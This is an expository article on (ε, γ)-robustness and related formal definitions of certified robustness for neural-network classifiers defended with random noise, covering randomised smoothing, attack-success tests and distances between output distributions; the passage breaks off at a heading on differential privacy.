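# (ε, γ)-robustness: formal guarantees for neural networks defended with random noise

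## Adversarial inputs, random noise and what a certificate is

(ε, γ)-robustness is a guarantee about classifiers whose answers are partly random. Roughly, it holds when a small change to the input moves the probabilities of the classifier's answers by at most ε, for all but a fraction γ of inputs. It belongs to the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong. One defence is to add random noise to the input, which is attractive because one can prove something about the result without looking inside the model.

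The term has no single standard meaning. Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019) use ε and γ in the sense above in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, but they also remark that there seems to be no broadly accepted definition of robustness to adversarial attacks. Other authors use the same letters for quite different quantities.

Most of the work concerns neural networks that classify images. Each image is a list of numbers x, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually between 0 and 1. The network f returns a label f(x), such as "stop sign".

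### Small changes and how to measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a list of small changes δ that an attacker adds to x so that the network mislabels x + δ. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, reproduce two well-known cases. In one, a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint for a person to notice. In the other, stickers partly cover a stop sign. Networks have failed on such signs, although people still recognise them at once.

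Authors differ on what counts as a successful attack. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, requires that f(x + δ) differ from the true label, whereas Anderson and colleagues require that it differ from f(x). The second definition doesn't use the true label, so one can check it on a model in use, but it doesn't establish whether f(x) was correct.

"Too small to notice" has no formula. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, call the idea hard to formalise and fall back, as most of the field does, on limiting the norm of δ, a single number for its size. Three norms are common:

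- The ℓ1 norm, ‖δ‖₁, is the sum of the absolute changes.
- The ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line length.
- The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest single absolute change.

If an image has three pixels and the change to it is δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0), then the ℓ1 norm of δ is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, its ℓ2 norm is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and its ℓ∞ norm is 0.4.

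The ball of radius α is the set of all changes whose norm is at most α, and these are the changes the attacker may make. With α = 0.5, the change above lies inside the ℓ∞ ball, on the edge of the ℓ2 ball and outside the ℓ1 ball. Every vector satisfies ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁, so a proof that covers the ℓ2 ball also covers the ℓ1 ball of the same radius, but not all of the ℓ∞ ball.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how much an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows a real image to change. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, an attacker could change one pixel by 255, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8.

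Choosing a norm means guessing what kind of change an attacker will make. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, compare a sticker in the camera's field of view, which alters a few pixels by a lot, with a change of lighting, which alters nearly all of them by a little. The number of altered pixels is the natural measure for the sticker, while ℓ2 or ℓ∞ fits the lighting better. Zhao notes that a norm ball makes the attacker's power explicit and reproducible but does not fully describe which images look alike to people.

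### Failed attacks and proofs

The obvious way to test a model is to attack it. One of the simplest methods, the fast gradient sign method, computes how quickly the model's loss (its measure of error) changes with each number in the image. It then moves every number by the full permitted amount α in the direction that raises the loss. To a first approximation, the loss rises by α times the sum of the absolute values of these rates, which can be large even when each rate is tiny. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If the loss changes with each at a rate of only 0.001, moving each by 0.01 raises the loss by about 1.5. Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, repeats smaller steps of this kind and pulls the result back into the ball whenever it leaves. It is often run from several random starting points.

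A successful attack proves that a model is not robust at that input, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is, because the search may have missed a perturbation that works. The history of early defences gives good reason to suspect such misses. Lecuyer and colleagues recall that researchers proposed model distillation as a robust defence and that others soon broke it. Another group argued that adversarial images would rarely work in the physical world, because the slightest camera movement rotates and rescales them, but researchers later developed an attack that withstands both changes.

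Randomness alone does not protect against this cycle. An attacker can average over many draws of a network's noise and attack the average, a technique called Expectation over Transformation. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, acknowledge that this technique can overcome randomised defences and use it to test their own networks.

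A certificate is a proof that the prediction is the same at every point in a stated ball around a given input. The proof holds however clever the attacker is, and even if the attacker has a copy of the network, because it covers every point, including those that no known search would find. The certified radius is the radius of that ball.

Every input has some true distance to the nearest point where the model's label changes. A successful attack gives an upper bound on that distance, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If an attack flips the label with a change of ℓ2 norm 1.2 and a certificate covers radius 0.6, the true distance lies between 0.6 and 1.2. A small certified radius may mean that the model is fragile or only that the proof is weak.

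Proofs of this kind are hard to produce for ordinary networks. Cohen and colleagues divide the methods available in 2019 into exact methods, which determine whether a harmful change exists, and conservative methods, which either certify that none exists or give no answer. Nobody had shown that the exact methods work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes). The conservative methods worked on larger networks, but not on ones large enough for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Many also depended on details of the network's architecture. Adding random noise avoids both problems because the proof relies on the distribution of the noise, which the designer chooses and knows exactly, and applies to any network.

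### One network, three classifiers

Noise turns one network into several classifiers, and much confusion in the literature comes from mixing them up. We will use one example throughout to show how they behave. An image x has two possible labels, A for "stop sign" and B for "yield sign". The attacker can change the image by a limited amount, measured in ℓ2 norm. The defender adds independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.5 to every number in the image. Over all draws of the noise, the network labels the noisy image A with probability p_A = 0.9 and B with probability p_B = 0.1.

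The *base classifier* is the network f itself, which always returns the same label for the same image. The figure of 0.9 describes f's behaviour on noisy copies of x, so f could still return B on the clean image.

The *randomised classifier* adds noise once, runs f on the result and returns the label. It returns A nine times in ten and B one time in ten, at random, so the same image submitted twice may get two different labels.

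The *smoothed classifier* returns the label that f gives most often over all noisy copies, which here is A. Its answer is always the same, even though its definition involves noise. Nobody can compute that answer exactly for a neural network, because it depends on infinitely many noisy copies, so in practice people estimate it from a finite sample.

An attack affects the two classifiers differently. If an attacker's change δ lowers the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.7, the randomised classifier's error rate rises from 10 to 30 per cent, but the smoothed classifier still returns A. If a larger change lowers the probability of A to 0.49, the randomised classifier's error rate rises to 51 per cent, while the smoothed classifier switches to B and is wrong every time. Robustness of the randomised classifier is therefore a matter of degree, expressed as a limit on how far its output probabilities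 can move, whereas the smoothed classifier is robust only if its label stays the same for every change in the ball.

Pinot and colleagues, who defined (ε, γ)-robustness, study the randomised classifier, while Cohen and colleagues study the smoothed one. Pinot and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper that randomised smoothing uses the noisy network to build a new classifier, whereas they study the noisy network itself. A result about one classifier does not carry over to the other without a further argument.

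Lecuyer and colleagues use a close relative of the smoothed classifier that averages the scores the network gives each label, whereas Cohen and colleagues count votes. The two rules can disagree. If the network scores label A at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 on three noisy copies, and label B gets the rest each time, then A wins the vote two to one, but B has the higher average score, 0.57 against 0.43.

On a 224 × 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 norm of about 194, hundreds of times the size of the changes it is supposed to guard against. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the noise helps because the large random changes drown out the small deliberate one. The geometry supports this explanation, because the noise spreads over 150,528 directions and its standard deviation in any one of them is only 0.5. A deliberate change δ of ℓ2 norm 0.5 shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by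 one standard deviation along a single direction, so the clouds around x and x + δ still overlap heavily. Any f therefore receives much the same mixture of images in both cases.

The drawback is that f has to recognise objects despite the noise. Noisy images look so unlike clean ones that a network trained only on clean images can't be relied on to label them correctly, so Cohen and colleagues train the base classifier on images with noise of the same level σ.

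### A short history

Several groups had already tried noise or voting over nearby points as a defence without proving anything about it. In February 2018 Lecuyer and colleagues gave the first proof, for a system they called PixelDP. They adapted it from differential privacy, a data protection standard that limits how much any one record in a database can affect the output of a computation, by treating the image as the database and its pixels as the records. As far as they knew, PixelDP was also the first certified defence to work on a network of ImageNet size. That September, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced the privacy argument with one based on the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and could certify larger changes with the same noise. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues gave the technique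 its present name, randomised smoothing, and proved the largest ℓ2 radius that anyone can certify from σ, p_A and p_B alone, which is about 0.64 in the running example. Pinot and co-authors published their analysis of the randomised classifier in the same year.

### Letters

These papers share an alphabet and disagree on what it stands for. A dash in the table marks a letter with no fixed role.

| Source | ε | α | γ |
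|---|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues | strength of the privacy guarantee | the perturbation itself | — |
| Li and colleagues | limit on the size of the perturbation | order of the Rényi divergence | weight of one term in the training loss |
| Cohen and colleagues | the noise | probability that a certificate is wrong | — |
| Pinot and colleagues, 2019 | permitted movement of the output | limit on the size of the perturbation | share of inputs exempt from the guarantee |
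| Pinot and colleagues, 2021 | permitted movement of the output | limit on the size of the perturbation | — |
| Anderson and colleagues | limit on the size of the perturbation | — | — |

The clash over ε causes the most trouble. In the survey by Anderson and colleagues, ε = 0.5 describes how much an attacker may alter the image. For Pinot and co-authors it describes how far the output may move in response. From here on the letters follow the 2019 definition, with separate symbols for the rest, whatever the original papers wrote:

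- The radius α is the largest change to the input that the guarantee covers, in a stated norm.
- The output tolerance ε is the largest permitted distance between the outputs before and after the change.
- The exception share γ is the largest share of inputs, under the distribution that the data come from, on which the guarantee may fail.
- The certification error η is the probability that a certificate computed from random samples is wrong.
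- The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise on each number in the input.
- The top-class probability p_A is the probability that the base classifier returns its most frequent label under the noise, and p_B is that of the runner-up.

A model that meets all three limits is called "(ε, γ)-robust at radius α". The phrase must include the radius because any model is robust to a change of size zero.

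## What it means for a model to be (ε, γ)-robust

In their 2019 note, Pinot and colleagues first define robustness for an ordinary classifier h, which always gives the same input the same label, and then extend the definition to classifiers with random outputs. The first definition needs only the radius α and the exception share γ, and the second adds the output tolerance ε.

### Fixed labels

A classifier h is (α, γ)-robust if

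P_x [ there is an x′ within distance α of x such that h(x′) ≠ h(x) ] ≤ γ.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call the quantity on the left the prediction-change risk.

P_x is the probability that the statement in brackets is true for an input x drawn from the data distribution, so common kinds of input count for more than rare ones.

The condition "there is an x′" is strict, because a single point in the ball with another label makes x a failure, however hard that point would be to find. The attacker chooses x′ after x is drawn, and so can tailor the change to each image. An attacker who had to choose a single δ in advance and add it to every image would do less damage.

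The comparison is with h(x), as in the definition of an attack by Anderson and colleagues, and not with the true label.

The last part, "≤ γ", limits how common failures can be. If an attacker can change the label of 70 images in a test set of 1,000, the prediction-change risk on that set is 0.07. The classifier is then (α, 0.07)-robust and (α, 0.1)-robust on that set, but not (α, 0.05)-robust. The same γ holds at any smaller radius, because a smaller ball contains fewer points that could have another label.

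For some classifiers one can work out γ exactly. Let h(x) = sign(x₁), so that the label is "+" when the first number in the input is positive and "−" otherwise, and let x₁ follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The boundary between the labels is the set of points where x₁ = 0. An attacker with radius α can move x₁ by at most α, so the label can change only if x₁ lies within α of 0. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal number is below t. The share of inputs within α of the boundary is then

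γ = Φ(α) − Φ(−α) = 2Φ(α) − 1.

At α = 0.1 this is about 0.08, at α = 0.5 it is 0.38 and at α = 1 it is 0.68. The result is the same for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms because the best attack changes only x₁. An attacker who had to add 0.1 to x₁ for every input would flip only those with x₁ between −0.1 and 0, about 4 per cent of inputs.

### Why fixed labels need an exception share

The failures in this example lie along the boundary, and moving or bending the boundary would only put other inputs there. If the input space is connected, meaning it cannot be split into separate open pieces, and every region of it has positive probability, then a fixed-label classifier can reach γ = 0 at a positive radius only by giving every input the same label.

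Suppose h returns at least two different labels. Then some point z has points with another label arbitrarily close to it. If there were no such z, every point would lie inside a small region with a single label. The points with one of these labels would then form an open set and the remaining points another, which is impossible in a connected space.

The ball of radius α/2 around z contains a point w whose label differs from that of z. Any input x in this ball is less than α from both z and w. Since z and w have different labels, at least one of them has a label different from h(x), so every x in the ball is a failure. The ball has positive probability, so the prediction-change risk is above zero.

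The argument doesn't show how large γ must be, and it depends on both conditions. If the data leave a gap around the boundary, so that x₁ never falls between −1 and 1, then sign(x₁) has γ = 0 at every radius below 1. Digital images don't form a connected space either. With 256 brightness levels per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, two different images are at least 1/255 apart, so below that radius the attacker can't change the image and every classifier has γ = 0. The argument applies best to the continuous models of data that theorists use, and it shows why a definition meant for those models must allow exceptions.

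Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, judges the model against true labels and gives an exact condition for a finite data set, where γ = 0 is possible. An exception share of γ is achievable if and only if, for at least a share 1 − γ of the data points, h gives the correct label throughout the ball around the point. In Chu's example, an attacker can reach a wrong label from three of ten points, so the classifier passes with an exception share of 0.3 and fails with 0.299. Two points with different true labels can both be safe only if they are more than 2α apart. Otherwise, their midpoint lies in both balls, and h would have to give it two labels.

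In 2021, Pinot and colleagues stated a version for fixed labels that allows no exceptions. Every input that the classifier gets right must keep its label throughout the ball. The classifier sign(x₁) fails this requirement at every positive radius, even if it classifies every input correctly, because the few inputs next to the boundary change label within the ball.

### Random answers

Write M(x) for the distribution over labels from which a randomised classifier M draws its answer on x. One can't test such a classifier by checking whether two answers differ, because in the running example two independent draws on the same untouched image already differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Pinot and colleagues compare the distributions instead. With D for some measure of the distance between two distributions, M is D-(α, ε, γ)-robust if

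P_x [ there is an x′ within distance α of x such that D(M(x′), M(x)) > ε ] ≤ γ.

The outer probability, the ball and the allowed share of exceptions are the same as before, but the test for failure is different. An input now fails if some change within the ball can move the output distribution by more than ε.

One choice of D is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the worst change in the ball lowers the probability of "stop sign" from 0.9 to 0.7, the total variation distance is 0.2. The image passes when ε = 0.2 and fails when ε = 0.15. Other choices of D give other guarantees, so the full statement has to include the distance as well as the three numbers.

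The fixed-label definition is a special case. A classifier that always returns the same label for x is a randomised classifier that puts all its probability on one label, a distribution called a Dirac measure. The total variation distance between two such distributions is 0 if their labels agree and 1 if they differ. So when 0 ≤ ε < 1, the condition D > ε holds exactly when h(x′) ≠ h(x), and the three-number definition reduces to the two-number one. At ε = 1 the guarantee is trivial because no input can fail.

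Pinot and colleagues show the match using what they call the trivial distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 otherwise. It agrees with total variation for fixed labels but works poorly for random answers, because the distance is 1 whether a label's probability drops from 0.9 to 0.899 or to 0.

### When the exception share can go

Randomising the classifier's answers can avoid the boundary problem. If we add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to x₁ before applying sign(x₁), the classifier returns "+" with probability Φ(x₁/σ) = Φ(2x₁). This probability rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1 as x₁ increases, passing through 0.5 at the boundary.

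If an attacker moves an input from x₁ = 0.05 to x₁ = −0.05, the ordinary classifier's label flips from "+" to "−", while the randomised classifier's probability of "+" drops from 0.54 to 0.46. This drop of about 0.08 is the largest that an attacker with α = 0.1 can cause at any input, because Φ is steepest at 0. The randomised classifier therefore has ε = 0.08 and γ = 0. The ordinary classifier has γ = 0.08 at every ε below 1, because the attacker can flip its label on about 8% of inputs. The two figures of 0.08 match only because of the choice σ = 0.5.

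Any tighter tolerance ε makes the exception share γ nonzero again. The table gives the smallest γ for the same noisy classifier at the same radius, α = 0.1, with total variation as the distance.

| Output tolerance ε | Exception share γ |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 0.02 | 0.62 |

All four rows hold for the same classifier, so two published guarantees with different pairs of numbers may describe equally robust models. A guarantee with a smaller ε isn't always better. On inputs that pass, the output moves by at most ε, and on the others it could move by as much as 1. Averaged over all inputs, the worst movement is at most (1 − γ)ε + γ. The row with ε = 0.05 ensures only that this average is below 0.44, while the row with ε = 0.08 ensures that it is at most 0.08.

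Pinot and colleagues drop γ in their 2021 definition, under which a randomised classifier is (α, ε)-robust if D(M(x), M(x + τ)) ≤ ε for every input x and every change τ of norm at most α. This is slightly stronger than setting γ = 0 in the 2019 definition, which still permits failures on a set of inputs with probability zero. The 2021 definition also does not depend on a data distribution, so the guarantee still holds if the model is later given images unlike those its designers expected.

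They can use such a strict condition because the noise has the same distribution at every input. A change of norm α shifts that distribution by the same amount at every x, so one bound covers all inputs, whatever the network does afterwards. Their longer 2019 paper kept γ in its definition, but its theorem on noise already gives only α and ε.

Turning the random answers back into a fixed label removes the advantage. In the half-space example, the smoothed classifier returns "+" exactly when Φ(2x₁) is above 0.5, which means x₁ is positive. It is therefore the same function as the original sign(x₁), and its exception share at α = 0.1 is again 0.08. The constant-classifier argument applies to every smoothed classifier, because a smoothed classifier gives each input a fixed label.

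### A changed prediction and a wrong prediction

Nothing so far requires the model's predictions to be correct. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) calls a classifier *stable* on an input if no permitted attack changes its prediction, and *robust* if that prediction is also correct. The same paper points out that a classifier that always predicts the same class is stable against every attacker but useless. Under the 2019 definitions, such a classifier has γ = 0 at any radius.

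Diochnos and colleagues found three tests in the literature for whether an attack succeeds. Let x be the original input, c(x) its true label, and x′ the altered input.

- Under the prediction-change test the attack succeeds if h(x′) ≠ h(x).
- Under the corrupted-instance test it succeeds if h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the model has given the altered input a label other than the true label of the original.
- Under the error-region test it succeeds if h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the model is wrong about the altered input itself.

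The half-space example shows how much the tests' results can differ. Suppose the true label is sign(x₁) and the attacker has radius 0.1. For three classifiers, the table gives the ordinary error rate and the share of inputs on which an attack succeeds under each test.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign(x₁), always right | 0 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0 |
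| sign(x₁ − 0.2), boundary slightly off | 0.079 | 0.078 | 0.118 | 0.158 |
| always "+" | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.540 |

The perfect classifier has a prediction-change risk of 8 per cent, although no attacker can make it give a wrong answer. Moving x₁ from 0.05 to −0.05 changes its answer, but the true label changes too, so the new answer is correct. The useless classifier in the last row has the lowest prediction-change risk of the three.

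The corrupted-instance and error-region tests agree when h is right about x and the true label is the same throughout the ball. Diochnos and colleagues accept that both assumptions are reasonable for some image tasks. For example, a change that a person can't see doesn't turn a stop sign into a yield sign.

Prediction-change risk leaves out the model's ordinary mistakes, but adding the ordinary error to it gives an upper bound on the corrupted-instance risk. If h gives some x′ in the ball a label other than c(x), then either h already misclassified x or its label changed between x and x′. The corrupted-instance risk is also at least as large as both the ordinary error and the prediction-change risk. The ball includes x itself, so ordinary errors count, and if h(x) and h(x′) differ, they can't both equal c(x). For example, a classifier with an ordinary error of 5 per cent and a prediction-change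 risk of 8 per cent has a corrupted-instance risk between 8 and 13 per cent. For randomised classifiers, Pinot and colleagues prove similarly that the error under attack is at most the ordinary error plus ε, with total variation as the distance.

No such bound exists for the error-region test if small changes to an input can alter its true label. Diochnos and colleagues study a simple learning problem where this happens. Each input is a string of bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the true label is "yes" exactly when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true label depends on 5 bits, but the learned classifier returns "yes" only if those 5 and 15 irrelevant ones are all 1. Their formulas give an ordinary error of 3.1 per cent. An attacker who can flip up to six bits can change the prediction on only 5.8 per cent of inputs, so the model looks accurate and robust.

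The same attacker can make the model wrong on every input. The attacker needs at most five flips to set the relevant bits to 1, which makes the true label "yes", and at most one more to ensure that an irrelevant bit is 0, which makes the model answer "no". The model's prediction doesn't have to change, because the attacker can change the true label instead. Training could plausibly produce such a model, since FIND-S, a textbook algorithm for this problem, often returns rules with too many conditions.

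Diochnos and colleagues conclude that the error-region test should be the default because it is the only one of the three that always corresponds to a mistake. But it needs the true label of every altered input, and nobody has labelled those. Pinot and colleagues defend leaving out true labels because neither the attacker nor the model's provider knows the true distribution, and the provider wants to check the model before deploying it. They add that their definition still ensures correctness when M(x) gives the true label a high probability, because every distribution close to M(x) must do so too. For images and small radii, leaving out true labels seems reasonable, so long as a report of ε and γ also gives the ordinary accuracy. For data in which a small edit can change the right answer, a low γ may hide the most important failures.

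### Other definitions with two numbers

Readers can't interpret the numbers in "(0.5, 0.1)-robust" without a definition. One is usually the radius. The other may be a share of inputs, a change in the output or a probability that the proof is wrong.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, use the pair for a radius and an error rate against true labels. They constructed a task for which a robust classifier exists but is too hard for a broad family of learning algorithms to find. Their definition covers two classes and applies the error limit to each separately. If the classes are equally common and an attacker can push 14 per cent of one and 2 per cent of the other to the wrong label, the overall share is 8 per cent, but the second number must be at least 0.14. This prevents the exceptions from being concentrated in one class, which the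 definition with a single γ allows.

Chu's 2026 paper defines (ε, γ)-robustness by a radius and a share of data points, as described above, and calls this the standard definition, citing 2023 and 2024 work by Pal and colleagues. It is the corrupted-instance test with a share of data points allowed to fail. Other papers from the same years use the same notation for other things, so Chu's paper alone doesn't settle which definition is standard.

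Chu also extends the definition to attackers whose changes are limited over the whole data set rather than for each input. In the simplest version, each change can be any size as long as the average is at most the radius. In the half-space example, an attacker limited to 0.1 per input flips 8 per cent of inputs. An attacker limited to an average of 0.1 can flip 40 per cent by moving only the inputs with x₁ between about −0.52 and 0.52 just across the boundary.

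For regression models, which predict a number such as a price, the natural second quantity is the change in that number. Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, call a model (ε, δ)-robust at an input if every change smaller than ε alters the prediction by at most δ. Their models are sums of many decision trees, and they prove the property by translating the trees into logical formulas for an automatic solver. Since a guarantee at one input reveals little about the whole model, they also define ρ, the share of inputs in a given set at which the property holds. They measure ρ for each model and do not set a target in advance. Their ε, δ and 1 − ρ correspond to α, ε and γ here. This is the closest parallel to the definition of Pinot and colleagues, though the models output fixed numbers instead of distributions.

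*ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) relaxes a different part of the statement. It allows a small share of the points x′ inside a single ball, less than ε, to have another label, instead of none. For example, if x₁ is the half-space classifier's only coordinate, the ball of radius 0.1 around 0.05 runs from −0.05 to 0.15, and the quarter of it below 0 lies on the other side of the boundary. The input passes for any ε above 0.25, although an attacker can easily change its label, so the guarantee covers random disturbances better than deliberate attacks.

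*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) gave an earlier probabilistic definition of robustness, "{δ₂, η}-strong-robustness". Under this definition, if a second classifier gives two inputs the same label, the model under test must, with high probability, also give them the same label.

Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *SPLITZ*, define (ε, α) certified robustness for a method that adds noise partway through the network. Here ε is the radius, and for every x′ in the ball, f(x) and f(x′) must agree with probability at least 1 − α over the randomness of the classifier. Taken literally, this is a strict requirement on random answers. In the running example, two independent draws on the same image agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so α would have to be at least 0.18 even without an attack. But Zhong and Tandon also call 1 − α the confidence,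 and their main theorem gives a certified radius that is correct with probability 1 − α. Their final classifier returns the most frequent label, which is fixed. Their α is therefore best read as the certification error η, not as a share of inputs.

The table puts these definitions side by side, with the nearest equivalents in the letters used here.

| Source | Notation | First number | Second number | Equivalent here |
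|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues | (ε, δ) | limit on the perturbation | share of each class that an attacker can push to a wrong label | α; γ against true labels, per class |
| Pinot and colleagues, 2019, fixed labels | (α, γ) | limit on the perturbation | share of inputs whose label can change | α; γ |
| Einziger and colleagues | (ε, δ) | limit on the perturbation | permitted change in a predicted number | α; ε |
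| Pinot and colleagues, 2021 | (α, ε) | limit on the perturbation | permitted movement of the output distribution at every input | α; ε, with γ = 0 |
| *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* | ε, with radius r | share of one ball that may have another label | radius of the ball | no equivalent; α |
| Zhong and Tandon | (ε, α) | limit on the perturbation | probability that the certificate is wrong | α; η |
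| Chu | (ε, δ) | limit on the perturbation | share of data points that an attacker can push to a wrong label | α; γ against true labels |

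## Measuring how far the output distribution moves, and the link to differential privacy

An output tolerance of ε = 0.1 has no meaning until the distance D is specified. Suppose a change to the stop-sign image moves the randomised classifier's output from P = (0.9, 0.1) to Q = (0.8, 0.2), where the first number is the probability of "stop sign" and the second is the probability of "yield sign". This movement measures between 0.04 and 1, depending on the choice of D.

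### Distances between two distributions

For P and Q the trivial distance is 1, because the two distributions are not identical, and the total variation distance is 0.1.

Pinot and colleagues, in their longer 2019 paper, give another way to interpret total variation distance. If we draw one answer from each distribution and link the draws so that they agree as often as possible, the distance is the probability that they still differ. In this example, we can link the draws by using the same random number between 0 and 1 for both. The answer from P is "stop sign" if the number is below 0.9, and the answer from Q is "stop sign" if it is below 0.8. The answers differ only if the number falls between 0.8 and 0.9, which has probability 0.1. Two independent draws would differ with probability 0.26.

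The *Rényi divergence* of order λ > 1 compares ratios of probabilities. For a list of labels i it is

D_λ(P, Q) = 1/(λ − 1) × log Σ_i q_i (p_i/q_i)^λ,

with the natural logarithm, and with an integral in place of the sum for continuous distributions. As λ falls to 1 it becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ_i p_i log(p_i/q_i). As λ grows without limit it becomes the *maximum divergence*, the logarithm of the largest ratio p_i/q_i. The divergence never decreases as λ rises.

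Unlike the first two distances, the Rényi divergence depends on which distribution comes first. With the altered output first, its value at order 2 is log(0.8²/0.9 + 0.2²/0.1) = log 1.111 = 0.105.

| Distance | Altered output first, D(Q, P) | Original output first, D(P, Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 |
| Total variation | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Kullback-Leibler (order 1) | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.105 | 0.061 |
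| Maximum divergence | 0.693 | 0.118 |

The last row has the largest gap. The probability of "yield sign" doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, and log 2 = 0.693. In the other order, the largest ratio is only 0.9/0.8. The 2019 definition of robustness puts the altered output first, and the 2021 definition puts the original first. The order makes no difference under the 2021 definition, because for any two inputs within distance α of each other, each serves as both the original and the altered input. The order can matter once a share γ of inputs is exempt.

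The two measures also differ in range, since total variation distance never exceeds 1 while the Rényi divergence has no upper limit. If the original output is (1, 0) and the altered one is (0.999, 0.001), the total variation distance is 0.001, but the Rényi divergence of the altered output from the original is infinite, because the altered output gives positive probability to a label that had probability zero.

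Pinot and colleagues choose between distances based on how well each suits the task, how many other distances it controls, and how easy it is to compute. They consider total variation the most natural choice for classification, but it is hard to compute in general. The Rényi divergence controls many other distances and has a simple formula when the noise is Gaussian, so they prove their results using it and then convert them to other distances.

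### Carrying a bound from one distance to another

The conversion follows from a lemma in the same paper. Suppose φ is a non-decreasing function and D₁(P, Q) ≤ φ(D₂(P, Q)) for every pair of distributions P and Q. Then a classifier that is robust in D₂ with radius α, tolerance ε and exception share γ is also robust in D₁, with the same radius and exception share but tolerance φ(ε).

To see why, take an input that passes the test in D₂. Every altered input in the ball moves the output by at most ε in D₂, and therefore by at most φ(ε) in D₁, so the input also passes the test in D₁. Any input that fails in D₁ must then also fail in D₂, so γ does not grow. For example, a guarantee in the maximum divergence holds with the same ε at every Rényi order, because Rényi divergence never decreases as the order increases.

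For total variation, Pinot and colleagues prove that Rényi robustness with tolerance ε, at any order λ ≥ 1, gives robustness with tolerance

ε′ = min{ (3/2) × √(√(1 + 4ε/9) − 1), (e^(ε+1) − 1)/(e^(ε+1) + 1) }.

The first expression comes from solving a known inequality, K ≥ 2T² + 4T⁴/9, for T, where K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and T is the total variation distance. The second comes from another known inequality, K + 1 ≥ log((1 + T)/(1 − T)). K is the Rényi divergence of order 1, which is no larger than the divergence of any higher order, so both bounds on T still hold when a higher-order divergence replaces K.

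A Rényi tolerance of 0.5 gives a total variation tolerance of 0.49. For small ε the first expression is close to √(ε/2), so halving the total variation bound requires a Rényi tolerance about four times smaller. Above about ε = 1.9 the second expression gives the tighter bound. It stays below 1 for all ε, but the guarantee is already weak at ε = 2, where the bound is 0.91.

Converting the divergence to a total variation distance gives a loose upper bound. In the stop-sign example, the order-2 divergence of 0.105 gives a bound of 0.23, but the actual distance is 0.1. Total variation distance gives no such bound on the divergence. For example, the outputs (1, 0) and (0.999, 0.001) have a total variation distance of only 0.001, but the order-2 divergence of the second from the first is infinite.

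### Why noise can enter at any layer

Applying the same function to two random outputs cannot move their distributions further apart, a fact known as the *data-processing inequality*. Suppose a change to the image moves the probabilities of "stop", "yield" and "speed limit" from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). The total variation distance is 0.1. If a later step reports only "stop" or "not stop", the probabilities are (0.7, 0.3) both before and after the change, so the distance is 0.

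Applying a deterministic function to the outputs of two distributions cannot increase the Rényi divergence between them, because the function can only relabel or merge outcomes, and merging outcomes averages their probability ratios. The formula raises each ratio to the power λ, and for λ > 1 the power of an average is at most the average of the powers. Pinot and colleagues conclude that a Rényi-robust output stays robust, with the same α, ε and γ, after any deterministic function is applied to it.

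A neural network is a chain of functions, so we can write a noisy network as h(g(x) + Z), where g is the part before the noise Z and h is the part after it. To bound how far the output distribution moves between inputs x and x′, we only need to compare the distributions of g(x) + Z and g(x′) + Z, because h cannot increase the distance between them, however complicated it is. If the noise is added directly to the image, g leaves x unchanged and h is the whole network.

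If the noise is added deeper in the network, the guarantee also depends on how much g can magnify a change in its input. Lecuyer and colleagues call the largest ratio of output change to input change the sensitivity of g. If the first layer can double distances, a change of size 0.2 in the image may become 0.4 where the noise is added, and the noise needs twice the standard deviation to give the same guarantee. Training tends to enlarge the signals before the noise, which weakens the guarantee, so they hold the sensitivity of those layers fixed during training. The argument fails if any connection bypasses the noise and carries x into h.

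They recommend adding the noise early because sensitivity bounds loosen with each layer. For ImageNet, they added the noise inside an autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce its input, and placed the autoencoder in front of a large classifier that others had already trained. The data-processing inequality extended the guarantee to the output of the classifier, which they only had to fine-tune.

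### Differential privacy

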